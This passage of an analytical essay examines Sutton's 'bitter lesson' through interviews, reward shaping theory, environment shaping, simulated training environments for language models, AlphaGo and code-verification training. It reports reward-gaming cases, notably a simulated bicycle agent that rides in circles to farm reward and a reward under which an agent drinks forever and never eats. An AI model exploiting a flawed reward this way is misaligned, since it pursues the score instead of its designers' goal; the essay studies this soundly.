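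Sutton was much firmer that there must be a goal. He said that without one there is no right or wrong and no better or worse, and that language models don't have one. When Patel objected that some models clearly have the goal of getting mathematics problems right, Sutton agreed that in mathematics they can have the goal of finding a proof. He said they are "in some way given" that goal, and he didn't object to people having supplied it.

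He also gave a reason for treating goals differently from other human knowledge. If the right thing to do has been defined, the learner can check people's beliefs about it against that definition. A chess program can learn from its results that a tip about bishops is bad, but not that winning is the wrong aim, because the results are good or bad only in relation to that aim. This is perhaps the strongest argument Sutton has offered for the narrow reading, and it isn't in the essay.

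Other parts of the interview support the broad reading. Patel said he took the lesson to be that tuning by human researchers may well work but scales much worse than computation. Sutton replied "Yep", although the words were Patel's. Patel then imagined a future with millions of AI researchers whose number grows with computation, and asked whether it might make sense to have them hand-craft solutions. On the broad reading it might, because the hand-crafting would no longer depend on a scarce supply of people. Sutton wasn't persuaded. He said AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience, and asked why anyone would bring in other agents' expertise to teach it. Only the narrow reading explains why he still objected to borrowed solutions when the supply of them was practically unlimited.

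A moment later Sutton asked who cares about the bitter lesson, since it is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and needn't apply to the next 70. He doesn't treat his essay as a law for deciding new cases, as both readings tend to do.

The second interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, appeared in August 2026. Sutton and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton summed up the lesson as a call for learning methods that scale with computation. When interviewer Alfred Lin added "Rather than scaling with data", Sutton changed it to "Rather than scaling with human input." This is the closest he has come to stating the broad reading himself. He now calls language models both a positive and a negative example, because they allowed an enormous increase in the use of computation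 but depend on a finite internet.

Javed extended the argument to the environments and data from which a system learns. The other interviewer, Sonya Huang, asked about synthetic data, which are training examples generated by a program. Javed answered that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good. Huang suggested that developers could settle this by training on each of two datasets and measuring which gives the better model. Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on vacation. Huang's answer seems better than he allowed, because a program could run that comparison repeatedly without asking anyone. The program would still need a measure of "better" that somebody trusts, and it could only choose among datasets that a person or program had designed.

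Huang also brought up self-driving cars, which several companies have trained mainly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator. He assumed they had built one, trained a car in it, found that the car behaved too differently on real roads, fixed the simulator, and started again. In that process, feedback from the real world went to the engineers, and the simulator improved only when they noticed a fault. Javed accepts simulators but wants agents to learn their own, so that an agent can correct its model of the world whenever a prediction fails.

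Sutton objects to synthetic data for a different reason. He thinks the data will be wrong, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one and can't contain what goes on in another person's mind. *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* (The Next Web, 2026) observes that this objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. Javed's question about the engineers still applies there, since checking answers doesn't produce the next set of problems.

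Neither man objects to people choosing the goal. Javed's main example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. He says several times that he wants this, then argues that the drone should learn how to do it from its own flights, without experts designing data for it. He applies the lesson broadly to environments and data but narrowly to goals. This position is consistent if people state a goal only once, but it is harder to defend if Mathewson is right about the real world, because an instruction to navigate by echolocation doesn't produce a score after each flight. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good flight and how the drone can measure it.

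Sutton also leaves less of the goal for people to specify than the narrow reading suggests. He told Patel that a human worker becomes useful by learning the particulars of a job, including what the people there like, "as opposed to what average people like", and that nobody can build in all of this knowledge beforehand. He told the Sequoia interviewers that an intelligent assistant has to know what its user wants and get better at this over time. What a client wants is clearly an objective, and Sutton apparently expects the agent to learn much of it on the job.

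### A thousand hand-written tasks

Under the narrow reading, whether a human contribution counts as hand-engineering depends on its content, while under the broad reading it depends on whether people have to keep producing more of it.

| | People write it once | People must write more for each gain |
|---|---|---|
| **It states an objective** | the scoring rules of Go | hand-written tasks with outcome rewards |
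| **It contains a solution** | convolution | Deep Blue's evaluation terms |

Under both readings, the rules of Go are acceptable and Deep Blue's evaluation terms are not. The readings differ on convolution, which is built-in knowledge but doesn't need a person to extend it every year. Sutton's essay doesn't resolve this difference, because he mentions convolution without criticizing it but also tells researchers not to build in symmetries.

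The hand-written tasks matter more in practice. Suppose a company wants a language model that can do bookkeeping. It hires accountants to write 1,000 tasks, each with a folder of invoices and bank statements and a small program that checks whether the final accounts are correct. The reward is 1 if they are and 0 otherwise. If each task takes an eight-hour day to write, the full set takes 8,000 hours. The tasks don't prescribe any steps, such as starting with the bank statements, so a method that no accountant has ever used would still earn a reward of 1 if the final accounts were correct.

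On the narrow reading this is as innocent as the rules of chess. On the broad reading it depends on what happens after the model has learned to do the tasks. Under the training method described earlier, a task teaches the model nothing if every attempt at it gets the same reward. With eight independent attempts and a probability $p$ of success on each, the chance of that is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

When the model succeeds half the time, this is less than 1%, and nearly all of the 1,000 tasks are useful. When it succeeds 99% of the time, the figure is about 92%, and only about 77 tasks teach the model anything on a given pass. By then, more computation doesn't help much, and the company has to go back to the accountants for harder tasks.

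The bookkeeping tasks and the rules of Go both specify only objectives, but a program runs out of things to learn from the tasks sooner. When a program learns Go by playing against itself, its opponent improves whenever it does, so the games stay close and the program can still learn from winning or losing them. The same scoring rule therefore provides new difficulties for as long as the program keeps improving.

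The tasks alone aren't enough to judge how bad this is for the company. If a model that has learned these 1,000 also does well on a hundred thousand bookkeeping jobs that nobody wrote down, then the 8,000 hours were closer to a one-time effort. If the accountants can write a program that keeps producing new and harder cases, such as ones with a missing receipt or a second currency, each further gain takes less work, although Javed would ask who decides which cases are worth producing. Under the broad reading, the judgment of the same tasks could therefore change from one year to the next, but under the narrow reading it couldn't, because none of the tasks specifies how to balance the books.

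## Hints in reward functions and training environments

A model that nearly always fails also learns very little from the accountants' 1,000 bookkeeping tasks. Suppose an untrained model gets the accounts right once in a thousand attempts. All eight attempts will then fail on about 992 of the tasks, so the model learns something from only about 8 of them on the first pass. The company could pay for many more attempts, nearly all of which would fail. It could also give the model partial credit, such as 0.2 for matching every invoice to a payment.

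Designers call partial credit of this kind *reward shaping*. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) compares it to animal training. A trainer who wants an animal to press a lever can wait for it to hit the lever by accident, but the animal learns sooner if the trainer also feeds it for approaching the lever. Partial credit helps even after the first success, because a single score at the end of two hundred steps doesn't show which steps contributed to it.

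Laud acknowledges that shaping rewards carry prior knowledge and considers this their main attraction. He quotes a 1996 survey in which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore argued that researchers would have to give up learning from a blank slate and build in bias to solve highly complex problems. That is nearly the opposite of Sutton's advice in 2019. But reward shaping is a less clear case of what Sutton warned against than this contrast suggests, because it is mathematically possible to give a learner some kinds of advice without changing its objective.

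### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned some reward on every lap because part of each circle took it closer to the goal.

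A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising situations. When the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives a bonus of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step the learner has to wait for it. If $\gamma$ is 1, the bonus is just the change in potential, and a fall costs the learner as much as the same rise would earn.

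They proved that a bonus of this form doesn't change which policies are best, and that no other kind of bonus guarantees this in every task. A different bonus may still leave the best policies unchanged in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve a task's best policies.

Adding up the bonuses over a whole episode of $N$ steps shows why the theorem works:

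$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, as the value predictions did in chess. The learner can't change where it started, so if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the bonuses add up to the same total for every route.

Suppose the bicycle is three moves from its goal, with positions A, B and C before it. Each move costs 1, arriving earns 10, and there is no discounting. One designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Another uses a potential of −3 for each move still to go, which gives A, B, C and the goal potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0. With this potential, a move towards the goal also earns 3, but a move away loses 3. On a straight ride, both designers' rewards are −1 + 3 = 2 for the first move, 2 for the second, and −1 + 10 + 3 = 12 for the third, or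 16 in total. The totals differ once the bicycle turns round:

| Route | Original reward | 3 for each move towards the goal | Bonus from the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| From A to B and back once, then to the goal | 5 | 17 | 14 |
| From A to B and back 100 times, then to the goal | −193 | 116 | −184 |

Under the one-sided bonus, each trip to B and back adds 3 to the total and subtracts 2, so the bicycle can keep raising its total by never arriving. The potential adds exactly 9 to every route's total, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes a similar contrast between rewarding a learner for how good its situation is and rewarding it for an improvement.

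### Taking the bonus back at the end

The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of an episode is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has no reward but a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner one step away from both gets 900 for the worthless ending and 109 for the good one. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the learner had built up.

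The chess programmer's bonus for captures has the same fault: the program keeps the bonus after the game. A bonus of 0.1 for each net point of material is the change in a potential equal to 0.1 times the program's material balance. If the potential drops to zero at the end of the game, a program that gets checkmated while 16 points ahead loses the 1.6 it had gained and scores −1. One that wins while 5 points behind regains the 0.5 it had lost and scores +1. The programmer can therefore still use the bonus to show that captures are usually good, while keeping winning as the program's objective.

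This advice also has the same effect as putting the knowledge in the learner's initial value estimates, as Sutton and Barto's footnote recommends. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives bonuses from a potential with one that receives no bonuses but starts with each value estimate raised by $\Phi(s)$. He proves that, given the same experiences, both make identical updates. They also behave identically under almost all the usual ways of choosing actions. The proof covers learners that store their values in a table, and Wiewiora leaves open how far the equivalence holds when there are too many situations for a table.

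The potential is only a first guess, so experience can correct it, but this may take a very long time. Wiewiora points out that if a learner's first guesses are too low, the time it needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. The theorem guarantees that bad advice leaves the best policy unchanged, but this doesn't help if the learner never finds that policy.

A potential can also contain far more than a rough hint. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, a learner had to cross a grid on which its moves sometimes went astray, and the potential was an estimate of how many steps remained, which anyone with a map could write. But Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value of every situation under the best policy. With that potential, the learner can tell from the next reward whether it made the best move, so it has almost nothing left to work out.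 The designer would have to solve the whole problem before writing such a potential.

The two practical tests give conflicting results for potentials, as they did for reference answers, because the designer may need to know a solution, yet a better solution that nobody foresaw will still score higher. On the narrow reading, a potential is built-in knowledge of how to solve a problem, which Sutton argues against in his essay. But his objection is weaker here than against Deep Blue's rook feature, because more training can correct the potential. On the broad reading, what matters is whether somebody has to write a new potential for every task.

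### How practitioners choose rewards

In practice, people seldom use a theorem to choose rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners about the last reward function they had designed, and 92% had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a learner, looked at how it behaved, and changed the reward.

Booth and colleagues point out in a footnote that Sutton and Barto break their own rule that a reward should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it. The textbook's program Dyna-Q+ replaces the reward $r$ with $r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of time steps since the program last tried the action in that situation and $\kappa$ is a small constant. If $\kappa$ is 0.01, an action that the program hasn't tried for 10,000 steps earns an extra reward of 1. This bonus is about how to learn,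 but it contains nothing about any particular maze or game, so it seems closer to the general methods Sutton recommends than to a chess program's rule about rooks.

Booth and colleagues used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty to study what trial and error does to rewards. Food is in one corner of a grid and water is in another. An agent has 200 steps, and its objective is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

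A reward function in this world is a list of four numbers, one each for when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The list (0, 0, 1, 1) rewards the agent exactly when it is not hungry, which is the objective. A designer who knows that the agent has to drink before it can eat might add a hint by also rewarding it for not being thirsty.

The team first tested 5,196 such lists, after discarding those that obviously encoded the wrong task. They trained ten agents on each list with a standard learning algorithm, then repeated this with different settings for the discount factor and the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates). The lists ranked very differently under different settings, though the rankings should have been similar if some rewards were simply better than others. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means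 no relation, the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. With the list (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), agents averaged between about 87,000 and 102,000 hunger-free steps over all of training when the discount factor was 0.8, but only between about 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99.

Changing the whole algorithm had similar effects. In a test of 107 lists on four algorithms, one list led to 232,055 hunger-free steps with one algorithm and 107 with another. The best list differed in five of the six pairs of algorithms, and in the sixth it was the plain objective, (0, 0, 1, 1), for both. A hint that suits today's algorithm may therefore be useless with next year's, and someone has to redo the tuning. This is very close to Sutton's original complaint, except that the knowledge is in the reward rather than the agent.

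The team also watched 30 people design rewards for the same world. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. A thorough course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify as an expert, but 18 of the 30 were doctoral students or had a doctorate. The participants tried about four rewards each. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain objective, but 97% of them added hints to the reward.

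Even in such a small world, 16 of the 30 participants, or 53%, submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy under their reward did worse than the best policy under the plain objective. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

The study's other main finding was that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. This figure includes only participants who tried more than one reward and whose final choice worked at least in the easier layouts. Each of the 15 had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted a reward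 that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

Booth and colleagues trace many of the invalid rewards to participants' habit of rating how good each condition was. They found that 83% of participants did this, and only 30% said anything about how rewards add up over time. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and 1 for neither. These numbers are quite reasonable as ratings of comfort, but the best policy under them is to drink until time runs out and never eat. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on most steps, while an agent that walks to the food may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step.

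A potential would have avoided this. The agent would gain 0.3 when it stopped being thirsty and lose it when thirst returned, so it would earn nothing by staying at the water. But participants could set only four fixed numbers, one for each condition, which can't express a bonus for a change in condition, so they couldn't give this safe kind of hint. The 53% may therefore overstate how often designers go wrong when they can write any reward they like. In other ways the participants' task was easy, because the world was tiny and the true objective was known. Designers who don't have a true measure of success can't discover that a reward is invalid.

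### Hints outside the reward

A designer who removes every hint from the reward can still put hints in the environment. *Position* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024), a paper on training robots in simulation, calls this *environment shaping*. It distinguishes modelling, where engineers build a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings, from shaping, where they alter that copy to make the task easier to learn. It argues that shaping is now the main bottleneck, because engineers often leave the learning algorithm at its default settings and spend their effort on the environment. Javed's question about how many engineers it took to build a simulator also applies here.

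To measure how much this work matters, Park and colleagues took three simulated robots from a popular benchmark and removed one design choice at a time. They then tested every trained policy in an environment with no shaping at all. The scores below are comparable only within a column:

| What they removed before training | Humanoid | Robot hand | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,554 | 38,777 | −45 |
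| Intermediate rewards | 5,237 | 0 | −2,789 |
| The designers' set of actions | 67 | 21,530 | −2,499 |
| The designers' choice of observations | 0 | 2,114 | −2,656 |
| Early end to failed attempts | 705 | 0 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 5,735 | 0 | −17 |
| Varied goals | not tested | 141,155 | −2,516 |

The humanoid lost less than a third of its score without intermediate rewards, but it lost its entire score without the designers' observations. Most of the help it received therefore came from outside its reward function.

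Observations are part of the problem specification when they match what the finished system will be able to sense. A bookkeeping model should see the invoices because an accountant would see them. The four-legged robot's environment goes further. It converts the robot's speed into the robot's own frame of reference, calculates the direction of gravity relative to its body, rescales the numbers, and leaves out most of the simulator's other data. Its designers could do this only because they already knew which quantities matter for walking. Giving the learner all the raw data would also be unrealistic, since a simulator holds exact information that a real robot could never sense. Removing that information makes the problem more realistic, but calculating the useful quantities for the learner gives away part of the solution.

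The set of actions can be an even stronger hint. Park and colleagues treat the turning force of each motor as the unshaped choice. The robot hand's designers instead had the learner choose target positions for the joints. Their code averaged each target with earlier ones and turned the result into forces. This builds in some knowledge of how to move smoothly, but it also rules out some patterns of force. If the best way to turn an object needed one of those patterns, the learner could never find it, whereas it can eventually overcome a misleading potential. But if the real hand accepts only target positions, the restriction is a fact about the problem.

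Starting states can contain hints, depending on whether the finished system will really start in them. To train a humanoid to get up after a fall, engineers drop it from a height in simulation and begin training from the position it lands in. This states the problem well, since real falls also leave robots in awkward positions. For a hand that has to turn objects, engineers sometimes train a separate policy to grasp them first, and start the main training from its successful grasps. If the job includes picking up the object, the engineers have solved the first part of it in advance.

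The rule for ending an attempt can also act as a hint. In the benchmark, the humanoid's attempt ends when its torso drops below a certain height. This keeps the learner from spending time on the floor, and without it the score fell from 7,554 to 705. But because every fall ends the attempt, the humanoid gets no practice at getting up. For a robot hand fixed to a table, ending the attempt when the object drops out of reach probably reflects the real task.

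Engineers can also choose the order of the tasks. A four-legged robot learns to run fast more easily if training starts with commands to move slowly and gradually raises the speed. This order is a hint that walking is a useful step towards running, which the learner would otherwise have to discover. It doesn't change the objective as long as training ends with the speeds the engineers want. If most commands stay slow to the end, the learner is optimising for the wrong mix of tasks.

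The strangest number in the table is the 141,155 for the robot hand, which scored more than three and a half times as much when it trained with a single goal, probably because the unshaped test also had a single goal and the varied goals made the hand practise things the test didn't measure. If the owner wants the hand to turn an object to any position, the varied goals are part of the objective and the test is too narrow, but if the owner needs only one position, the varied goals are an unhelpful hint. The code is the same in both cases, as it is with the penalty for jerky movements.

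### A simulated help desk

The same questions arise in the office-like environments that developers now build for language models. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. The model handles customer support for a fictional computer-parts retailer. The retailer's records cover more than 2,500 customers, orders, products, policies and other items, and the model has 23 tools for searching and changing them. A judge model checks the final response against a rubric written by experts. The reward is the share of criteria met, so a partly correct response receives partial credit.

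The way tools report their results partly determines what the model can observe. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every order for a product in November. The search tool returns at most ten results at a time and gives no sign that there are more. The model received exactly ten, which went back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. The environment's designers deliberately left out a line saying that more results were available, because they wanted the awkwardness of real company data. If the software in real support departments shows such a line, leaving it out makes the training task harder than the job. Otherwise, adding it would spare the model from having to work out that orders might be missing.

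In another task, a customer wanted the price of a particular computer. Claude Opus 4.6 added up the prices of the parts and never checked whether the shop sold the same computer ready-made for less. A tool that searched both parts and ready-made computers and returned the lowest price would have prevented this mistake, but only because its designer had noticed that both were worth checking. The environment does include a tool that checks whether parts are compatible, which also saves the model some reasoning. Including it is fair if human support staff have one, and many shops probably provide something similar.

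The starting state could also give away a step. When a customer complained about a monitor, GPT-5.2 searched the help articles for general advice and missed the right one. A better approach was to look up the customer's order, find out which monitor it was, and then search for that product. If the task had opened with the order on the screen, the model wouldn't have needed to think of looking it up.

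Mehta and colleagues trained an open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 of these tasks, with 16 attempts at each. After one pass, the share of 150 unseen tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. Its scores also rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three tests built by other groups. Surge AI has an interest in good results from its own product, and the gains on outside tests are modest, but they are some evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of one imaginary shop. If the environment had mostly revealed the answers, the model might have learned only those quirks.

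Developers can also reduce the need for hints by choosing tasks of the right difficulty. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), also from Surge AI, describes how experts check leading models' responses while writing each task and its criteria, aiming for tasks on which models sometimes succeed. Choosing tasks this way doesn't show models how to solve them, but the experts have to repeat the work whenever models improve, so the narrow and broad readings disagree about it, as they did about the accountants' tasks.

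People may not need to write the hints themselves, because a program can search for them. Park and colleagues tested a method called Eureka, in which GPT-4 writes 16 versions of a reward function as code, a learner trains on each, and the best version goes into the prompt for the next round. After five rounds, or 80 versions, the four-legged robot scored 0.986 out of 1 for following commands, compared with 0.973 for the human design. GPT-4 did about as well when it wrote only the observations or only the actions and people chose everything else. When it wrote the reward and the observations together, the score fell to 0.196, and when it tried to write the reward, observations and actions, it produced no working code. These results are from 2024 and GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer models may do better. Training time is a more stubborn problem, since every version needs its own training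 run and some robot policies take weeks to train. The search replaces much of the designers' trial and error with computation, as Sutton would want, although GPT-4 also drew on what people had written about robots and code. People also had to choose the score for how closely the robot followed commands before the search began.

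## Labels, demonstrations and human text

People supply three main kinds of training data: labels, demonstrations and ordinary text. A *label* gives the right output for an input, such as "stop sign" for a photograph. A *demonstration* records the actions a person took, such as the moves of a Go player or the steps of a worked solution. Ordinary text, which GPT-4 drew on to write rewards for a robot, mixes facts, goals and worked solutions. For example, a bookkeeping manual might state that the financial year ends in March, require the accounts to agree with the bank statement, and advise the reader to start with the largest payments. The date is a fact that any method would need, the requirement is an objective, and the advice is part of a solution.

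### Labels

Labels get around a common difficulty. As Barto and Dietterich explain, people read handwriting easily but can't say exactly how they do it, so they can supply examples but not a program. The learner looks for a rule $h$ that makes few mistakes on the examples. When the task is to name something, the usual measure of a mistake is

$$L(y, h(x)) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h(x) = y \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

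where $x$ is the image and $y$ is its label.

For any single image, the label is both the objective and the solution, since it defines the right answer and also supplies it. The two practical tests don't help much here, because nobody can write the label without knowing the right output, and no unforeseen output could be better than the label.

The formula is also essentially the reward for copying a chess expert, with 0 and 1 swapped. But a chess player wants the expert's move only as a means of winning, while someone who asks what a photograph shows wants the name itself.

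Labels look much more like objectives if we consider the general rule instead of the single image. Ten thousand labelled photographs of road signs specify what a good rule would output, but not whether it should use colour, shape or lettering, and a rule that nobody had thought of can still match every label. The collection also defines the scope of the task. Barto and Dietterich note that examples of the standard English character set contain no Greek or Hebrew letters. Leaving those letters out limits which characters the learner has to read without suggesting how to read them.

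The source of the labels also matters. Suppose a radiologist marks 1,000 scans as showing cancer or not, and gets 950 right. A program that made no mistakes would agree with only 950 of the labels, while one that copied the radiologist's errors would agree with all 1,000. If the labels came from later biopsies, and the biopsies were always right, the perfect program would score 1,000. The radiologist's labels specify one person's behaviour, so they penalise a program for being right where that person was wrong. The biopsy labels specify whether the patient has cancer, which is what the patient cares about.

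### Human moves in Go

A record of a Go game pairs each position with the move a person chose. The move is a label if the task is to predict what a strong player would do, but a demonstration if the task is to win.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a DeepMind team used such records for both tasks when building AlphaGo. The team first trained a network to predict the human's move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time in positions it hadn't trained on, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then trained a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network. The team says this stage adjusted the network towards "the correct goal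 of winning games", rather than towards accurate prediction.

Imitation was still useful in AlphaGo, which chose its moves by searching through possible continuations and used a network to suggest which moves to look at. The network trained to imitate people worked better for this than the stronger, reward-trained one. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one. The reward-trained network was the better basis for judging who was ahead in a position.

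In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Evidently, a program that starts from human demonstrations can still beat the best humans if it also trains on wins and losses.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind then removed the human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Before each move it simulated 1,600 continuations. This search usually found a stronger move than its network alone would have suggested, so the team trained the network to predict the search's choice and the game's winner. Each improvement in the network made the next search stronger. A new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them.

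Training minimised

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. The search's probabilities for the moves are $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the network's are $\mathbf{p}$. The middle term is ordinary imitation, because it penalises the network for giving a low probability to a move that the search gave a high one. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small.

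For comparison, the team trained a second network with the same architecture on human games. They used the same formula, but replaced the search's move probabilities with the human's move and gave the game's result much less weight. Both networks therefore learned by imitation, one from people and the other from a search that got stronger as the network improved.

The network trained on human games was better than the self-taught player at predicting human moves, with an accuracy of 60.4% on test positions from the server, and at predicting the winners of professional games. But the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. As in the backgammon example, training a network to predict human moves counts a better move than the human's as a mistake, so the network can get better at prediction without getting better at Go.

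The most famous result is less informative than this comparison because the team had also improved the network. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In a commentary quoted by Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh took the work to suggest that reinforcement learning can do much better than programs that rely on human expertise. He may well be right, but in separate tests, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, so better engineering probably explains much of the 100–0 score.

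AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and type of search as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for about 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. We can't tell how much of that gap came from the human games and how much from the features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so a program that started from human games could still become far stronger than any human.

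AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, a type of long capturing sequence, quite late in training, although human beginners learn them early. Demonstrations would have taught it ladders sooner, but they would also have discouraged it from playing the new corner sequences.

### Human choices that remained

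AlphaGo Zero still depended on several human choices. Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of Go that it used, which is unusually helpful:

| What people supplied | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| The legal moves and the way a game ends | the environment |
| Tromp-Taylor scoring, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss | the objective |
| The board as a 19 × 19 grid, which suits the network's design | partly a hint |
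| The fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value | a hint |

The symmetry of the Go board, which Sutton would rather leave out, counts as a hint because AlphaGo Zero could have learned it by playing more games. So the program didn't learn from the objective alone, although its hints were true of every position and nobody had to add to them as it improved.

These hints can't have been essential to the general approach. AlphaZero, the successor DeepMind described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), used one method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and beat a world-champion program in each within 24 hours of training. Chess positions can't be rotated in this way because pawns move in only one direction. DeepMind also wrote that chess and shogi arguably suit the network's design less well than Go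 does.

On the broad reading, the biggest change was the supply of games. The server only had games that people had played, while AlphaGo Zero could produce millions more by playing against itself.

### Predicting what people write

Language models start out much as AlphaGo did, by learning to predict what a person did next. At each point in a text, training penalises the model by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The text provides labels if the objective is to write what people would write, but demonstrations of uneven quality if the objective is to give correct answers.

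Suppose 90% of the web pages that say how many divisors 360 has give the correct answer, 24, and the other 10% say 22. A model that gives 24 a probability of 90% and 22 a probability of 10% has an average penalty of about 0.33. A model that gives 24 a probability of 99.9% has an average penalty of about 0.69, because its penalty is large whenever a page is wrong, so training will favour the first model.

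The model can still do better than its sources. A developer who always takes the more probable answer will get 24 every time, which is more accurate than the pages. But this works only when most of the pages are right.

There is a good case that this kind of training builds in human knowledge. A model that learns to count divisors from those pages hasn't discovered anything. The text fails both practical tests for an objective, because somebody had to know a solution to write it, and a better method that nobody had written about would score low. Silver and colleagues give a related reason for dropping human games, which is that such data "may impose a ceiling" on the systems that learn from it. Sutton considers language models partly a good example of his lesson and partly a bad one.

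The opposing argument is that training on human text isn't hand-engineering, because the researchers don't have to understand what the model learns. Deep Blue's engineers had to understand rooks to write a feature about them, but the people who train a language model don't need to know how to count divisors, and the same training program works on text about law or chemistry. The model also has to learn a rule that produces the text, because the researchers don't supply one. Most people speak their language grammatically without being able to state its rules, so nobody could have built in all of that knowledge by hand.

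I think these arguments are about different things. The text used in pre-training contains solutions, even though training on it isn't hand-engineering of the kind that went into Deep Blue. Similarly, no DeepMind researcher had worked out the 30 million human moves by hand, and the program eventually played better without them.

The larger difference is that a computer can determine who won a game of Go but can't score most of what people write. Until somebody finds a way to score an essay or a piece of advice, developers can't replace all the text on the internet with self-play. Mathematics and code are exceptions, because a program can check many of the answers. In those fields, researchers can take a model already trained on text and compare further training on expert solutions with further training on rewards.

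### Expert solutions compared with rewards

One such comparison uses Dafny, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained a model with 35 billion parameters on a collection of human-written Dafny programs. In one task the model had to supply the missing proof for a correct program, and in the other it had to write both the program and the proof. These are the percentages of unseen problems on which the final version passed the checker:

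| Training | Proof only | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Copying the reference solutions | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Reward of 1 for a valid proof, 0 otherwise | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Graded reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Training the model to copy expert solutions made it worse than no training at all. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the test required working with the checker over many turns. The model trained on rewards had practised this over as many as 20 turns, using the checker's feedback to revise its work, while the copying model was trained only on finished solutions. Ma and colleagues think that finished proofs don't show a model what to try when its current attempt is failing.

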